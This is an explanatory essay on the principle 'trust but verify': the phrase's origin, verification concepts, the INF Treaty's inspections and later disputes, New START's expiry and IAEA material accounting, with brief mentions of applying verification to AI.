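# "Trust but verify" as a principle for governing powerful technology

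## The origin of the phrase and what it asks for

"Trust but verify" is a translation of a rhyming Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Ronald Reagan made it the motto of nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. California has since adopted it for advanced AI. Under this principle, people accept a promise about a dangerous technology only if they have a way to check it, usually a record that an outsider can compare with evidence from another source.

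### A slogan from 1938

Suzanne Massie, the American writer on Russia who taught Reagan the phrase, called it "an old Russian saying" when she spoke to her former college for Vassar's *Suzanne Rohrbach Massie ’52*. It is probably younger than that. Nikolay Shevchenko of the news site Russia Beyond pointed out in 2019 that Vladimir Dal's vast nineteenth-century collection, *Proverbs of the Russian People*, has nothing similar in it. English-language writers often credit Lenin, who did tell his followers again and again to take nobody's word for anything, but the saying itself does not occur in his works. Konstantin Dushenko, who studies the origins of sayings, dates its use as a set phrase to 1938, late in Stalin's Great Purge. (Dal may have missed it, of course, and people may have said it for years before anyone printed it.)

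In January of that year the Communist Party's Central Committee condemned local party organisations for persecuting members indiscriminately. On 7 February *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, explained the new policy on managing party members in a leading article headed "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify". According to the article, only an enemy had an interest in spreading blind distrust, and the right way was to trust while also verifying, supervising, helping and encouraging. Two weeks later a Moscow party paper printed the version with "but". The slogan therefore began as a call for less suspicion, at a time when suspicion had been destroying lives on a large scale.

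In 1938, the party was checking on people it could dismiss or arrest. Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev had such power over the other, so every check needed the consent of the side being inspected. Much of the difficulty of arms control comes from this need for consent.

### How Reagan came to use it

Massie first met Reagan in January 1984 and briefed him on Russian life until 1988. In *Reagan’s Evolving Views on Russia and Their Relevance to Today*, Massie (2008) described a lunch with him shortly before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. When she asked what he wanted from the Russians, he said he wanted to get rid of every atomic weapon. As they parted, she told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and taught him "trust but verify" in English and Russian. She gave much the same account in The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014),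 adding that she had told him an actor could learn it in a minute.

Massie's memory is not perfect. In the 2008 lecture she dated her first meeting with Reagan to 24 January 1984 and counted 22 meetings in all, but *The Reagan Years 1984-88*, a page on her website, dates the first to 17 January and lists seventeen more. She may also have got the phrase from someone else. The Los Angeles Times article *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* reports that Dmitri Shagin, a Leningrad dissident whom Massie had questioned about proverbs and jokes, said he had watched Reagan on television and heard the president repeat his words.

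The date of the lunch, however, is consistent with a document that Massie did not write, the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) from the first Reykjavik meeting, on the morning of 11 October 1986. Jack Matlock took notes for the American side. In the memorandum, Reagan says that verification is likely to be one of the hardest subjects and quotes the proverb in Russian and English. Gorbachev smiles and says he knows it. He then agrees that both sides must be confident of compliance, and later in the meeting he offers verification by any means necessary, including inspections on Soviet soil.

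That conversation was private, and it is not settled when Reagan first used the phrase in public. He had done so before the treaty signing of 8 December 1987, the occasion people usually remember. The news agency UPI (1987) reported that day that Reagan had "reiterated" his personal arms control maxim, and the *Los Angeles Times* reporter in Moscow the following May recalled him using it in speeches and at earlier summits. If Massie is right about the lunch, Reagan first used the phrase publicly in the fourteen months before the signing.

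The treaty signing made the phrase famous. According to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Reagan warned Gorbachev that his pronunciation might cause difficulty, then recited the maxim. "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev replied, to laughter. "I like it," said Reagan. (Massie remembered Gorbachev asking why he used it all the time.) Reagan then described what the words would mean in practice: inspection teams living on each other's territory, and several other kinds of on-site inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Historic Missile Treaty Signed* also interpreted the phrase as a reference to the treaty's provisions against cheating. A Times reporter in Moscow noted that it did a good deal to placate American conservatives who disliked the treaty.

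Reagan explained the phrase in his farewell address of 11 January 1989 (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1989). He argued that the détente of the 1970s had rested on Soviet promises, while his own policy rested on deeds. He wanted the new closeness to continue for as long as the Soviets acted helpfully. If they stopped, the United States should at first hold back its punches, and if they persisted, it should pull the plug. He summed up this advice as "trust but verify", "play, but cut the cards", and "watch closely". He added, "And don't be afraid to see what you see", which matters because a check is useless to someone who will not look at the result.

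Later American officials made the wording stricter. In 2013, after the chemical attack on Ghouta, Secretary of State John Kerry announced a framework with Russia for disposing of Syria's chemical weapons. He said that Reagan's adage needed an update and that the new standard was "verify and verify". In July 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States must "distrust and verify" in dealing with China.

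### What a check consists of

Suppose a paint factory must get rid of its stock of a banned solvent. In April the owner writes to the regulator that the factory had 100 drums left and that an outside incinerator burned all 100 in March. The letter is a *declaration*, a party's own statement of what it has, what it has done or what it has destroyed.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what a party is doing. The regulator might put a camera on the public road outside the factory gate and count the lorries. The footage would show that drums left the site in March, but it could not show what was in them and would miss anything that had left in February. Somebody would still have to compare the information collected with the letter.

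*Verification* is that further step of testing a declaration or promise against evidence that the declaring party does not fully control. An inspector learns little from the factory's own stock book, because the owner who wrote the letter also keeps the book. The incinerator's weighing slips and the solvent supplier's invoices are better evidence, because the owner would have to corrupt two other firms to make them agree with a false letter.

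A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. *Correctness* means that what the owner declared is true, and the weighing slips are strong evidence of this because they show that 100 drums of the right weight arrived and burned. *Completeness* means that the owner left nothing out, and no slip from the incinerator can show that there were never 110 drums. An inspector can test the claim that something exists by going to look at it, but has no obvious place to look to confirm that nothing else exists.

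Inspectors usually deal with this problem by checking the accounts. Suppose the supplier's invoices show that the factory bought 300 drums over the years, and its paint output accounts for about 195 of them. About 105 should have been left, but the owner declared 100. The difference of five could be due to spillage, sloppy records or a hidden stock, and the inspector cannot tell which from the arithmetic.

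Somebody must now decide what the five drums mean. This decision about whether the evidence shows that a party kept a rule is called the *compliance judgment*, and it is often political. The regulator can let the matter go, demand an explanation or prosecute. The choice will also depend on how dangerous the solvent is, whether the factory is the town's main employer, and whether the regulator is willing to admit having missed something for years, so two honest people can disagree about the judgment even if they agree on every number.

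All of this depends on the quality of the records. A *verifiable record* is one that someone made at the time of the event, that is protected against later change, and that others can compare with independent traces. The weighing slip meets all three conditions. The scale prints it while the lorry is there. The slips are numbered in sequence, so a missing one leaves a gap, and the incinerator and the haulier each keep a copy. Others can compare the weight with the supplier's invoices. The owner's letter, written weeks afterwards from memory or wishful thinking, meets none of these conditions. Protection against change does not help much by itself, since it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Exposing the false ones requires comparing the log with something outside it.

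In AI, the object of the check is usually a *model*, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers arrive at those numbers by *training*: they run the model on great quantities of data and adjust it until its outputs improve. Training a model and running it both take *compute*, computing power counted in operations or in chips. An *agent* is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes while working on a problem, which people can read as a partial record of its reasoning. (In the factory's terms it is nearer to the stock book than to the weighing slip, because the model under inspection produces it.)

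### Why a promise needs a check

The argument for the principle has four premises, and it is weaker wherever one of them fails.

People can learn whom to trust from broken promises when each one does little harm, as when a neighbour fails to return a ladder and the owner stops lending him things. This works badly for missiles, or for a solvent that has reached the town's water, because the harm has happened by the time anyone learns of the breach.

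Inspectors are needed when interests diverge and someone can gain by cheating in secret. A factory owner, for example, saves money by quietly dumping drums of waste instead of paying to incinerate them. Drivers don't need inspectors to keep them on the same side of the road, because their interests coincide and a driver who switches sides hits someone.

An owner who hid ten drums can write the same letter just as easily as an owner who burned every drum, so the letter alone doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. This is true even if most owners are honest. Calling an owner honest doesn't solve the problem, because the regulator can't see which kind of owner has written to her.

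What separates them is a check that a cheat would probably fail and an honest party would probably pass. Let p be the regulator's initial estimate that the owner is honest, h the chance that an honest owner passes the check, and c the chance that a cheat passes it. After a pass, the probability that the owner is honest is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × c).

Suppose 60 of 100 owners are honest. If all 100 send the letter, h and c are both 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. Now suppose the regulator adds an inspection that honest owners pass 95% of the time and cheats pass 20% of the time. Then 57 honest owners and 8 of the 40 cheats pass, so a pass raises the estimate to 57 in 65, or 88%. If cheats instead pass 90% of the time, 36 of them pass and the estimate rises only to 61%, so the regulator has paid for an inspection and learned almost nothing. She may still act as though she had learned a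 lot, which makes a weak inspection more dangerous than admitting there is none.

False alarms deserve the same attention. Of the 35 owners who fail the good inspection, 3 are honest. A regulator who treats every failure as proof of guilt will punish those 3, but excusing every failure as a mistake would let off the 32 who cheated.

A check can also change what people do. Suppose an owner gains G if cheating goes unnoticed, loses L if the regulator catches and punishes it, and has probability d of being caught. The owner does better by staying honest when d × L is larger than (1 − d) × G, which means when d is larger than G / (G + L). If the fine is four times the saving, any chance of detection above one in five makes honesty the better choice. If nobody will impose the fine, L is zero and no chance of detection deters anyone, which is the point of Reagan's remark about being willing to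 see.

Each side in an agreement also has reason to help the other check it. Kenneth Abbott, a scholar of international law, makes this point in his 1993 article "Trust But Verify" in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, which treats arms control agreements as arrangements for producing information. A state that signs one wants to find out whether the others are keeping their word, which requires sensors and inspectors. It also wants the others to believe that it is keeping its own, because if they come to doubt it they may stop complying themselves. Reassuring them requires openness, which means handing over data, letting inspectors in, and arranging its affairs so that they are easy to count.

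The honest factory owner has the most to gain from that second kind of effort. Without an inspection her letter is no more credible than a cheat's, so she has reason to invite the inspector, stack the drums in numbered rows and ask the incinerator's operator for spare copies of the slips. Reagan touched on this at the signing, when he said that the treaty embodied the need for *glasnost*, greater openness in military programmes and forces. But openness also carries risks. An inspector who counts drums may also see the recipe for the paint, and a state that shows an enemy its missile sites also shows the enemy where to aim. Because honest parties have secrets to protect too, a refusal to open up is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

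### Does checking cancel trust?

Critics have long complained that the phrase contradicts itself. They argue that anyone who checks does not trust, so "trust but verify" is a polite way of saying "don't trust".

That complaint is right if trust means confidence so complete that checking would be an insult, though no government has ever trusted another in that sense. But trust can also mean acting on a promise in a way that leaves you exposed if it is false. The regulator who lets the factory stay open until the inspector arrives trusts the owner in this sense. She still does after the inspection, since 8 of the 65 owners who passed were cheats. In Reagan's card game, the player who cuts the deck also trusts the dealer, because he has put money on the table. The cut is customary for every dealer, so it accuses no one in particular. Reagan seems to have seen no conflict between trusting and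 verifying. After his third long meeting with Gorbachev, he told Time that Gorbachev was civil, pleasant and affable, while standing by his maxim.

Reykjavik shows that checks do not remove the need for trust. Both leaders endorsed effective verification on the first morning, and they came close to a deal to abolish nuclear weapons. Yet according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research institute at George Washington University that published both sides' papers, that deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had developed. Verification reduces the trust an agreement needs, but the agreement can still need more than the two sides have. Kerry's and Pompeo's versions leave out this remaining need for trust, even though Kerry was announcing an agreement when he spoke his line. Some cheating gets past every check, so a government that completely distrusted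 the other side would have no reason to sign anything.

A more troublesome, empirical form of the complaint is that checking may be consistent with trust in theory but erode it in practice, because people who feel watched stop doing more than the minimum. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested something close to this in "The Hidden Costs of Control" (*American Economic Review*, 2006). They paired students as a principal and an agent. The agent began with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Each agent stated in advance what he or she would do in each case. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control can only help a principal who expects selfishness.

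With a minimum of 5 points, free agents gave 25.1 points on average and controlled agents gave 12.2. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. Control at these low minimums therefore cost the principals money, and most of them seem to have guessed that it would, because they left the agent free. With a minimum of 20, however, controlled agents gave more than free agents, 25.4 points compared with 17.4. Agents often said in a questionnaire that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed the 10-point minimum themselves, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it, which suggests that they resented the distrust more than the restriction.

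Later work has weakened the finding. In "Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension" (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 subjects. Their results largely conflicted with the original. Some agents still gave less when controlled, but the loss was mostly small and usually did not outweigh the gain from the minimum. In "Legitimacy of Control" (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that hidden costs were lower when the control did not single out one agent, and also when it protected the agent's own property.

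These students made no declarations that anyone could test, and they had no way to cheat. The principals imposed a minimum, which is more like a regulation than an inspection, and the stakes were small. It would be rash to infer from this how a navy or an AI company will react to inspectors, but the pattern deserves some weight. The original experiment found the largest loss where the minimum was lowest, because the principal gave offence and secured almost nothing in return. The weak inspection of the paint factory fails in much the same way. Schnedler and Vadovic's result favours rules that apply to everybody, like the cut in a card game. The inspections Reagan announced in 1987 applied to both sides, with inspectors living in each country.

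## The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, at the ceremony where they had their exchange about the proverb. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reproduces the text with an official history. The treaty gave each country three years to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers and support equipment, and banned it from ever owning, building or flight-testing any again. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which a rocket drives upwards before they fall on the target, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small pilotless aircraft. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. Neither side had to destroy its nuclear warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington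 research group, notes that either could refit them for weapons outside the treaty.

The main reason for the talks was the Soviet SS-20, a missile that could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres and that its crews could drive to new hiding places. In 1979 the NATO countries decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev settled on a ceiling of 100 warheads each for these missiles, and in 1987 they agreed to ban them entirely. The ban was easier to verify than a ceiling because any missile found after the deadline was a violation, whereas under a ceiling an inspector would have to determine whether it was one of those permitted.

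### From lists to inspections

Proposals for AI treaties now borrow from the INF Treaty's checks, which began with a declaration. Each side gave the other a list of every missile, launcher and site that the treaty covered, with map coordinates, site diagrams and the dimensions of each type of missile. The first lists gave each side's holdings as of 1 November 1987. Both sides updated them when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and every six months after that. Joseph Harahan's official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), gives totals of 859 American and 1,752 Soviet missiles for November 1987, and 846 and 1,846 for June 1988, when they were at 31 and 130 sites respectively. The treaty also had strict counting rules. For example, an SS-20 launch canister counted as a missile unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that it was empty.

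Between updates, the two governments reported changes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, message offices in Washington and Moscow. Each gave 30 days' warning before it destroyed missiles. Within 48 hours of moving a missile, it reported the start and end points of the trip and the missile's location at least every four days in transit. A single message proved little, but if a satellite photographed a convoy that matched no message, the government that moved it would need to explain why.

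Inspectors then checked the June lists in baseline inspections between 1 July and 29 August 1988. Washington gave 16 hours' notice that a team was on its way to Moscow, without naming the base it wanted to see. The team leader named it at least four hours after landing, and the Soviet escorts had nine hours to get the team there. The first team chose an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The base commander told the inspectors what he had and where it was. They then had 24 hours to search the site, including any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold something on the list, and finished in about eight. Both team leaders signed a report of the count in English and Russian, and each kept a copy, so the two rivals held the same verifiable record. The two countries carried out more than 150 baseline inspections that summer.

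The treaty also obliged each side to send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. Crews burned, crushed, cut up or exploded them, and in the first six months each side could also destroy up to 100 by launching them. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 11 May 1991. By then the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, exactly the total they had declared in June 1988.

That match is strong evidence that the declarations were correct, but little evidence that they were complete. To check completeness, the treaty relied partly on short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. If one side had hidden missiles at one of 100 eligible sites, and inspectors had visited 20 of those sites at random each year, they would have had a 20% chance of finding the missiles in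 any one year and about a 49% chance over three years. They would have had no chance of finding missiles at a site that had never been declared, because they could visit only declared and formerly declared sites.

Early in 1987 the Americans had asked for a broader right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, at short notice. When Moscow showed signs of agreeing, American agencies and allies had to consider that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in their own laboratories and factories. Washington dropped the demand that August.

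A gap in the declarations came to light in 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. Moscow said it had handed the missiles over before the signing, so they were no longer Soviet, and American officials accused it of bad faith. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the European states that owned missiles of this general kind, including West Germany, voluntarily destroyed theirs between 1991 and 2002. INF inspectors did not verify the destruction.

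### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Votkinsk plant, more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban. One of the SS-25's stages, the rocket sections that burn one after another, looked from the outside like a stage of the SS-20. A banned SS-20 could therefore have left the plant in an SS-25 container. To prevent this, the treaty allowed up to 30 Americans to live at the factory gate and monitor it day and night for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union got the same right at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

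At Votkinsk the American inspectors patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and measured what left by rail. Their Soviet counterparts watched 400 to 500 vehicles leave Magna each week and used a tape measure on any cargo big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II. Colonel George Connell, one of the first two American commanders at Votkinsk, told the *Boston Globe* that he was paid to be sceptical and that "everything is suspect". Relations were mostly friendly, though. The Soviet inspectors gave talks to Utah service clubs and lived in a new apartment complex with a pool and a tennis court.

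The worst dispute was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine that the Americans brought in to measure a missile's second stage through the walls of its container. They needed it because a tape measure could show that a railcar held something as long as a missile, but not which missile. The treaty allowed the scanner, and an agreement of December 1989 set out how to use it. In late February 1990, after the machine had been installed and tested, Soviet officials objected to the storage of scans on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety rules. The objection to the tape suggests that they worried about what else a stored image of a missile in current production might reveal.

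On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused, and the car sat in a building in the American compound under constant watch. On 9 March plant officials announced that they were taking it away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied his government its treaty rights. He had the car photographed, and they opened the canister at his request. Two more missile cars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant working out technical changes. The scanner was running by the end of March.

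The Americans lost a few scans, but they knew within minutes that something was wrong, could cite a written right, and still saw inside the canister. Both governments also wanted the treaty to last, which helped.

### Watching from above

Every state with satellites was already checking from a distance. Diplomats call these satellites and other remote sensors *national technical means*. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the term appeared in one US–Soviet treaty after another without a definition. The United States did not want to list its secret sensors, because anything missing from the list might lose the treaties' protection. The Soviet Union did not want to recognise American listening posts in third countries as legitimate. It had dropped its objection to satellite photography in 1963, without explanation,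 but it still maintained that taking photographs for military intelligence was different in principle from taking them to check a treaty.

The INF Treaty also did not define "national technical means". It barred each side from interfering with the other's means or using concealment to defeat them, except for cover used in normal training and maintenance. It added one new obligation to help the other side verify. Up to six times a year, either side could name a base for road-mobile intercontinental missiles. Within six hours, the other side had to slide back the roofs of the launcher shelters, bring the missiles out and leave them in the open for satellites to photograph until twelve hours after the request. This right lasted three years at most.

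### Adequate or effective

None of these measures could find a few SS-20s hidden in an undeclared shed, and American officials did not claim that they could. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, had explained the standard in 1979, when he defended the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons before the Senate. Verification was "adequate", a word officials had used since the Nixon years, if the United States could detect cheating that posed a significant risk and do so in time to respond.

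To Reagan's officials, "adequate" verification sounded like an excuse. The SALT agreements relied on national technical means alone, and since the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had been encrypting the radio signals its missiles sent during test flights, which made the missiles harder to assess. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, and Richard Perle at the Pentagon were among those who wanted "effective" verification, including measures that required the other side's cooperation, such as on-site inspection. They also took small violations seriously as a sign that Moscow might commit larger ones.

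Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the administration's own treaty before the Senate in 1988. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Brown could have used the same definition. The main difference was that Nitze had inspectors at Votkinsk, while Brown had only satellites and other sensors. Baker returned to the older worry about small violations in 1992, when he told the Senate that verification of the next treaty, START, should also reveal patterns of marginal cheating.

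An arms treaty can be worth signing even if some cheating would go undetected. Ten hidden SS-20s could have carried 30 warheads, when the Soviet Union had about 10,000 on its long-range weapons. Soviet generals would also have lost confidence in the hidden missiles over time, because they could not have test-fired them without a good chance that American sensors would notice. A country that insists on catching every violation will sign no treaty, and will then face the entire missile force instead of ten hidden missiles.

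The standard's weakness is that somebody has to decide what is significant. SIPRI's chapter argued that judging a violation is far more subjective than reading a satellite photograph and depends on the political mood at the time. It also warned that on-site inspection was "considerably more dubious than many in the West appreciate". This warning was too pessimistic, at least about inspections under a total ban between two governments that wanted to keep it.

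### The 9M729

The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no end date. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it identified in 2017 as the 9M729.

In November 2018, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly violated the treaty. The treaty let a country test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from a real one. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each flight looked legal, or at least arguable, by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range.

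The old inspections would probably not have caught this. They covered sites connected with missiles that existed in 1987, and the permanent monitors were stationed outside a ballistic missile factory. What the United States knew came from its own intelligence, most of which it would not show to anyone. The Soviets and Americans had both signed the reports from Rechitsa and the other bases, but in this dispute they had no document that both sides accepted.

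Russia denied the charge. American officials complained that it had at first refused to acknowledge the missile. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed foreign military attachés a 9M729 launch canister near Moscow and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, but the Americans did not attend. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, which observers could not determine by looking at the outside of a canister.

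Russia made three charges of its own. It said that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile defence tests were intermediate-range missiles, that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the treaty allowed rockets for research, that drones are not missiles because they return from their missions, and that nobody had ever fired a cruise missile on land from the type of launcher used in Romania.

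Russia's most awkward charge concerned the launchers, a land version of the Mk 41, which American warships use to fire Tomahawks. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 on a trailer. The test did not violate the treaty, which was no longer in force, and the Pentagon said the system was different from the one in Romania. The test still made Russia's suspicion seem less far-fetched, although it did not strengthen Russia's case for the 9M729.

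The other NATO governments backed the American accusation in December 2018. The United States suspended its obligations on 1 February 2019, and Russia followed a day later. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. The Trump administration gave the 9M729 as its main reason, and also pointed to China, which had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned.

Vladimir Putin then promised not to deploy missiles of this range unless the United States did so first. According to Washington, Russia had already deployed the 9M729, so the promise was false when he made it. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that the moratorium was over and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. That October, Reuters reported Ukrainian claims that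 Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, the missile's range is far greater than the 480 kilometres the attachés were told.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency and served in Reagan's Pentagon, had anticipated this problem. In a 1960 study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of being caught would not deter a violator who expected to gain anyway. He returned to the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article titled "After Detection—What?"

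Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses to a detected treaty violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured country usually has other business with the violator. That left military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it had given up. A violator who expects only this has nothing to lose, because it gains if undetected and breaks even if caught. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. It also requires the injured country to spend money and accept a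 faster arms race, so the threat is credible only to the extent that the country is willing to do both.

For years, the American response to the 9M729 was at most restorative. A 2014 article in the National Interest argued against leaving the treaty in anger and proposed better sensors in Eastern Europe to detect and track cruise missiles, which would deny Russia the benefit of its violation. That would have met Nitze's standard, but in Iklé's terms it would only have restored the earlier balance. Withdrawal did more, because it freed the United States to build missiles like Russia's. Since 2024 the United States has sent the army's Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawks, to the Philippines and announced plans to station long-range missiles in Germany. Moscow complained loudly about both, so it evidently considered them harmful to its interests. However, Russia kept its missile, and the American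 withdrawal freed it from the ban as well.

Defenders of the withdrawal reply that a treaty only one side obeys is worse than none. They have a point, since the United States spent more than four years on diplomacy after its accusation without result. But its secrecy also weakened its case. Iklé had wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial, and Roberts found that many allies had come to distrust American accusations after Washington could not prove earlier ones. NATO did not formally back the charge until more than four years after the United States first made it publicly.

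Detection has sometimes led to a remedy. One of the four cases in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* is the large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while it stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. The evidence was a building the size of a stadium and Gorbachev wanted the next treaty, two advantages the United States did not have with the 9M729.

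### New START and what remains

The INF Treaty's methods lasted longer in the agreements on intercontinental weapons. The latest of these, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base could pick one missile, and the hosts would open its nose and let them count the warheads, which stayed under covers. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all.

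Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its bases to inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own teams from travelling. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin suspended the treaty, though he promised to stay within its limits. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and over the next few months the United States stopped too.

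Without inspections, the State Department had to estimate Russia's warhead numbers. In its report on 2024, it said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of the year, but that it was highly confident there had been no large-scale violation. This fits Brown's standard, because the department could still rule out a large violation even though it could no longer tell whether there was a small one.

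In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally accepted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in more than half a century.

The United States and Russia can still watch each other with their own satellites, which can count silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways. Radars and ships track missile tests, and a worldwide network of seismic and other stations monitors for nuclear explosions. A 1988 agreement still requires each side to warn the other before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. But New START's ban on interfering with each other's satellites lapsed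 with the treaty, and neither side has the right to enter the other's bases. The biggest loss is the warhead count, because many missiles on both sides can carry more warheads than they do now, and crews can add them inside a closed silo without satellites detecting it.

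## Weapons declarations by South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

Under the missile treaties, inspectors mostly counted weapons that the other side admitted to owning. In the early 1990s, inspectors had a harder job in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq. All three governments had worked secretly on nuclear or other weapons, and each had to convince outsiders that its account of that work was complete. The inspectors accepted South Africa's account and found that North Korea's was false. Iraq failed to convince them of a claim that turned out to be largely true.

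The nuclear cases fall under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. A country that joins without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It then sends the agency an initial report listing its nuclear material, which inspectors check. Before 1991, they mainly checked that the listed material was there. Then they learned that Iraq had run part of a secret bomb programme at a site they regularly visited. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews with IAEA veterans by the American national laboratory PNNL, traces the agency's phrase "correctness and completeness" to discussions in those years in the office of its director general, Hans Blix.

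### Balancing the books

A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Inspectors therefore follow the material, much as the regulator followed the drums of solvent at the paint factory. For each part of a plant, over a period such as a year, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured closing stock.

The part in brackets is the book stock, the amount that should be there. If a plant handles only sealed items, such as finished fuel rods, the answer should be zero, and any other answer means somebody has made a mistake or taken something. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because scales and chemical tests have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and filters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts the expected error in a balance at 0.2% for a uranium enrichment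 plant and 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

Suppose a small plutonium plant and a large one each close their books for the year with an error of 1% of what they received.

| Kilograms of plutonium | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 500 |
| Receipts | 100 | 8,000 |
| Removals | 90 | 7,900 |
| Book stock | 30 | 600 |
| Measured closing stock | 29 | 560 |
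| Unaccounted for | 1 | 40 |
| Expected error (one standard deviation) | 1 | 80 |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", according to *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, a page by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. That is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. If a thief took 8 kilograms from the small plant, the gap would grow from 1 kilogram to 9, which is far too much to be measurement error. Nobody would notice the same theft at the large plant, where the gap would grow from 40 kilograms to 48.

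If the inspectors at the large plant want no more than one false alarm in twenty years, they must ignore any gap below about 132 kilograms, which is 1.645 times the expected error. A theft of 8 kilograms then raises the chance of an alarm in that year from 5% to about 6%. The inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs.

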